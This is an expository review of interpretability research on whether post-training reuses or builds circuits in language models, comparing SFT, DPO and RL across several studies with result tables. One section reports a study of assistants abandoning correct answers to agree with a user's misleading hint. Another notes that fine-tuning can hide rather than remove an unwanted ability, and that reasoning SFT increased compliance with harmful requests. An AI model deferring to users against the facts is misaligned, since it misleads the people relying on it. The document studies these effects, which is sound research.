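Gwern also proposes a cheap trial with arithmetic, so that the idea can be tested without spending billions and not every failure can be blamed on model size. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and look for a training schedule that makes small language models improve on them faster as training grows, even if their average scores are worse at first. They would then look inside the models for a valid method of calculation and check whether it replaced shortcuts during training. Nanda and colleagues did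 this for addition modulo 113, so the methods for this part of the trial already work on small networks.

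## Does post-training build new circuits or reuse old ones?

Pretraining produces a model that can continue text but is often a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, usually done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

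After this post-training, a model often solves problems it used to get wrong. Many studies conclude that it does so with circuits from pretraining, but this conclusion can mean quite different things. It can mean that the same parts still carry out the task, or that the model relies on those parts more than before. It can also mean that the model has gained no new abilities, which is a much stronger claim.

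### Finding the apple in Box F

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did much to establish the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits. They gave Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it descriptions of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and had them complete the sentence "Box F contains the". Two of the versions had been fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet they did much better on this task than the original model.

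Path patching in Llama-7B revealed a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. *Structure readers* gather information where the description mentions Box F. *Position detectors* use it to work out where in the text the object is, and *position transmitters* carry that position to the end of the prompt. *Value fetchers* then attend to the position and copy "apple". The researchers tested the same 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

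| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (small added weights) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit recovers 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and in the two arithmetic models it is more accurate than the full Llama-7B model. When Prakash's team searched those two models separately, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original circuit. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

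To find out which step had improved, the researchers ran both models on the same sentence and replaced the output of selected heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same heads in Goat-7B. Ordinary patching instead copies activity between two runs of one model on different sentences. Llama-7B became as accurate as Goat-7B with Goat's value fetchers, and Goat's position transmitters also helped substantially. These swaps can only work if the two models represent the information in much the same way, so fine-tuning had kept the old internal format.

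The experiment is good evidence that the improvement passes through the value fetchers, but it does not show that the improvement starts there. These heads come last in the circuit, so their output reflects every earlier change, including changes in the MLP blocks, which the search did not examine. The patched heads also came from the larger circuits, so some may not have belonged to the original circuit.

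### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to an ability that fine-tuning appears to remove. In one experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, and that letter was nearly always a. They then fine-tuned it to report the number of b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could either learn to count b's or keep counting a's and add one.

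With a low learning rate, the model mostly kept its old ability and added a small change on top, which the researchers call a *wrapper*. When they removed just 5–15 neurons, the model could count a's again and got worse at the new task.

They found something similar in models trained on simple children's stories. After one kind of fine-tuning to stop a model writing plot twists, only 12% of its stories had one. This was also the rate for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists:

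| Training steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model relearned much faster, so it must have kept some of the ability even when it rarely showed it. Fine-tuning may therefore hide an unwanted ability without deleting it.

The letter-counting experiment also produced exceptions. The model did learn to count b's, which it had hardly practised in pretraining, when the learning rate was higher and the difference between the numbers of a's and b's was not always one. Fine-tuning can therefore produce either a wrapper or a new ability, depending on the data and the learning rate.

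### Why assistants give in to bad hints

An assistant that has the right answer may abandon it when the user adds "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that alignment training teaches this behaviour because human raters like agreement. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traces the attention heads behind the behaviour through several stages of post-training.

They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading hint, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the output of eight attention heads with the output those heads gave on the same question without the hint. This reversed 69–92% of the answers that the hints had changed, while the same replacement in random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

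Pretrained models often followed hints when they read the question as plain text, so post-training did not create this behaviour. On the same questions in plain text, the post-trained model followed hints significantly less often than its pretrained version in four of six model families. In chat format, pretrained models seem more resistant to hints than post-trained ones only because they rarely answer correctly there and so have few correct answers to give up.

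Very little fine-tuning was enough to carry the behaviour over to chat format. A pretrained Llama model fine-tuned on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, gave in to hints at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Patching the same eight heads in the model fine-tuned on the smaller set reversed 54–73% of its changed answers.

A final RL stage then strengthened the effect. Across five pairs of checkpoints from just before and after this stage, hints had more influence after RL in 12 of 13 tests. In two of the pairs, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints such as "I think the answer is B", this moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61–73% of the way to the other's.

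In one model, some random sets of layers at first did equally well, but those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. When the researchers excluded all the layers they suspected, 20 new random sets for each model moved the effect by less than 30%. The evidence is therefore strong that RL made these models use an existing circuit more, at least for multiple-choice questions. The circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

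### The same heads, whatever the training achieved

Suppose a passage says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model can answer from the passage or from memory. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters in nine ways and measured how often it followed the passage. They also found the eight most important heads for this choice in most of the resulting models. Three of the nine were:

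| Training | Answers that follow the passage | Top heads shared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | – |
| RL, rewarded for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 of 8 |
| SFT, mostly on conflicting passages | 62.0% | 7 of 8 |
| DPO | 64.6% | 7 of 8 |

DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4% on a second test that matched its training data. Almost the same heads mattered whether training had changed the behaviour greatly or hardly at all, so the overlap in heads can't be used to measure how much a model has learned. A similar fact-recall task shared none of the eight heads, which means the overlap is not just due to heads that every task needs.

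The researchers also looked for a direction in the starting model's activity that separates the two kinds of answer. They took the difference between its average activity when it followed the passage and its average activity when it relied on memory. Adding this difference to the starting model's activity produced 35% of DPO's improvement, with side effects within the limits they had set.

Subtracting the direction from the trained models made them follow the passage much less. The SFT model scored about 40 percentage points lower than when a random direction was subtracted, although training had added only about 6 points on a similar measure. This suggests the direction is important for following passages in general, so removing it doesn't isolate what training added. The 35% result is more informative because a simple adjustment could produce part of the improvement without training. The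 rest might come from using existing components in a more complicated way, or from something new.

### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry of LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Zhang, Hao and colleagues compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after a final training stage. They used edge attribution patching to score the connections between attention layers and MLP blocks.

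Three of the pairs used *online* RL, in which a model keeps learning from answers it has just written, and the fourth used DPO. On school mathematics problems, with the longest stretch of each answer that the researchers could analyse, the results were:

| Model | Final training | Change in average connection score | Variety of scores (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | Online RL | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 |
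| Mistral | Online RL | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 |
| Distilled-Qwen | Online RL | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 |

Zhang's team suggest that online RL activates connections the model previously used little, because the model tries many different solutions during training. DPO learns from a more fixed set of answers, so it needs those connections less. The pattern was less regular when the team analysed only the beginning of each answer.

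The contrast with DPO comes from a single pair, which also differed from the others in its model and training data. The score multiplies the signal by the gradient, so a connection's score can rise because it carries a stronger signal or because the output has become more sensitive to the same signal.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL keeps more of a model's old circuit than SFT does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with each method. After two passes over the data, the SFT model's circuit contained 59.0% of the original circuit's heads, and the RL model's contained 72.5%. The RL model also retained more of its earlier abilities but learned the new task more slowly.

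These circuits are very large, so some overlap would occur by chance. The original one contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of all the heads in the model. In a comparison of complete circuits, the SFT model kept about 52% of the original heads, compared with 46% for a random set of the same size. The RL model kept about 68%, compared with 51% for a random set. The RL model's overlap is clearly above chance, but the SFT model's is only slightly above it. Repeated searches of an unchanged model can return different circuits, so training may not explain all the missing heads. The RL run started from an SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

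In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and RL models separately from the same starting models and on the same dataset. They then trained another network to describe the activity of the starting, SFT and RL models with one shared list of features. Most features were common to the starting and trained models. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made fewer, more gradual changes.

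They also examined questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right, and picked out features that were more active in the RL model across several tasks. Switching these features off made the RL model worse, and amplifying them made the starting model better, even on tasks the researchers had not used to find the features. This supports the view that RL strengthens something the model already had, and it is stronger evidence than the overlap of heads because the researchers improved the starting model without retraining it.

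### When the circuit changes a great deal

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studied a more drastic kind of post-training, which turns an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. Unlike an ordinary model, a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can use text on both sides of a gap. Developers had converted two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, into the diffusion models Dream and DiffuLLaMA.

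For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution scores. They then measured how many the original and the converted model shared, and in which layers the important parts were:

| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Overlap, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen2.5 → Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
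| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 |

Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An overlap of 0.008 means only about 16 of the 1,000 connections are the same. Even at the highest overlap, 0.290, more than half of them differ.

Kong's team conclude that conversion largely preserves the old circuit when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, as in the Mary-and-John and year tasks, and reorganises it when the model has to consider the whole sequence. The overlaps support this only loosely, because in the Qwen2.5 pair the phrase-filling task shared more connections than the Mary-and-John task did. The change in depth supports it more clearly. In both pairs, the important parts for Countdown and phrase-filling moved 9 to 12 layers earlier, while those for the Mary-and-John task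 moved slightly later.

Conversion changes all at once the training objective, the data and the way the model reads text, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits also keep changing during ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a circuit found before fine-tuning soon becomes a poor guide to which parts of the model to update.

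A large change need not mean that the model has learned anything new, because training can reorganise how a model does something it can already do. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models to reproduce their original outputs through fewer and fewer connections. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average about an eighth the size of those found in unchanged models at similar accuracy. Running the search without changing the weights produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases.

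### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave this dispute its slogan. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both tasks had a version in text and a version with images:

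| Score with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The contrast is consistent, but RL started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a stable format, so this isn't a comparison of two separate methods. Chu's team also define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, which the test doesn't measure. A model could fail the test by ignoring an instruction to change the card values, even if it had learned to play new hands well with the old ones.

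*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to generalise to training with the same instructions every time. When the instructions varied, SFT models learned to follow new ones. Training on example answers with written-out reasoning helped them solve harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the study's tests.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that earlier studies may also have stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on long solutions to mathematics problems, after checking that the final answers were correct. At first it got worse at several other tasks, but with more training it recovered and overtook the original model:

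| Training | Competition mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| 1 pass over 20,000 solutions | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 8 passes over 2,500 solutions | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 8 passes over 20,000 solutions | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

The two middle rows used the same amount of training, so repeating a small set worked better than seeing a larger one once. The quality of the solutions mattered too. After eight passes over a dataset of poorer ones, the science score fell to 38.4%. Solutions to the Countdown game, which has nothing to do with science, raised it to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models given the same data often just wrote longer answers. The training also made models more likely to reason their way into answering harmful requests.

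Wen and colleagues cite this work as showing that SFT can generalise as RL does, and they used its recipe after their own attempt at RL failed. But its main experiments compare SFT models with the original models, so they show that SFT can generalise but don't establish that it generalises as well as RL.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RL and SFT directly by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and testing it on twelve other kinds of task. RL raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but RL had learned from eight attempts at each problem. SFT came close to RL when it used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, and did about equally well when it used as many total attempts, about 138,000 including the wrong ones.

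SFT beat RL when 90% of its training solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one, but SFT was then partly copying the RL-trained model. The average score may also depend on whether a model answers in the expected format. One SFT model scored 1.1% on a multiple-choice test, worse than guessing.

The slogan is therefore too general. SFT can generalise well if it trains for several epochs on enough varied, high-quality solutions. This also limits what the circuit comparisons by Rojas Nunez and colleagues and Shi and colleagues can show, since a different SFT recipe might have changed the model differently.

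### Old parts and new abilities

Ordinary post-training changes a model's weights but doesn't add heads or MLP blocks, so even a new ability has to use existing parts. When Exoo and colleagues' small transformer gained the ability to solve sums with variables, it used an adder it already had.

A model can also improve a lot by using the same parts more reliably. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, it will solve the problem about 82% of the time. The circuit could stay the same while the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means the individual steps or the whole solution.

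The way RL works shows why both descriptions are tempting. In GRPO, a common form of online RL, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt counts according to

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. RL therefore strengthens solutions the model already finds at least occasionally. But as the model improves, it may begin to solve problems that it used to fail on every attempt, and it can then learn from those too.

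Some of the circuit studies could not have detected a new ability because they analysed only problems that both models solved. Zhang and colleagues did this with mathematics problems, and Kong and colleagues with all four of their tasks. Dream solved 47.7% of the Countdown problems and Qwen2.5 solved 23.6%, but only 20.3% were solved by both. The circuit comparison therefore left out more than half of Dream's successes, which were on problems that Qwen2.5 got wrong.

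A better test is to try to get the supposedly new behaviour from the starting model without training it. This is easy for misleading hints, because pretrained models already follow them in plain text. Gupta and Gupta produced about a third of DPO's improvement this way on passages that contradict a model's memory. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a different prompt or a better intervention might bring the behaviour out.
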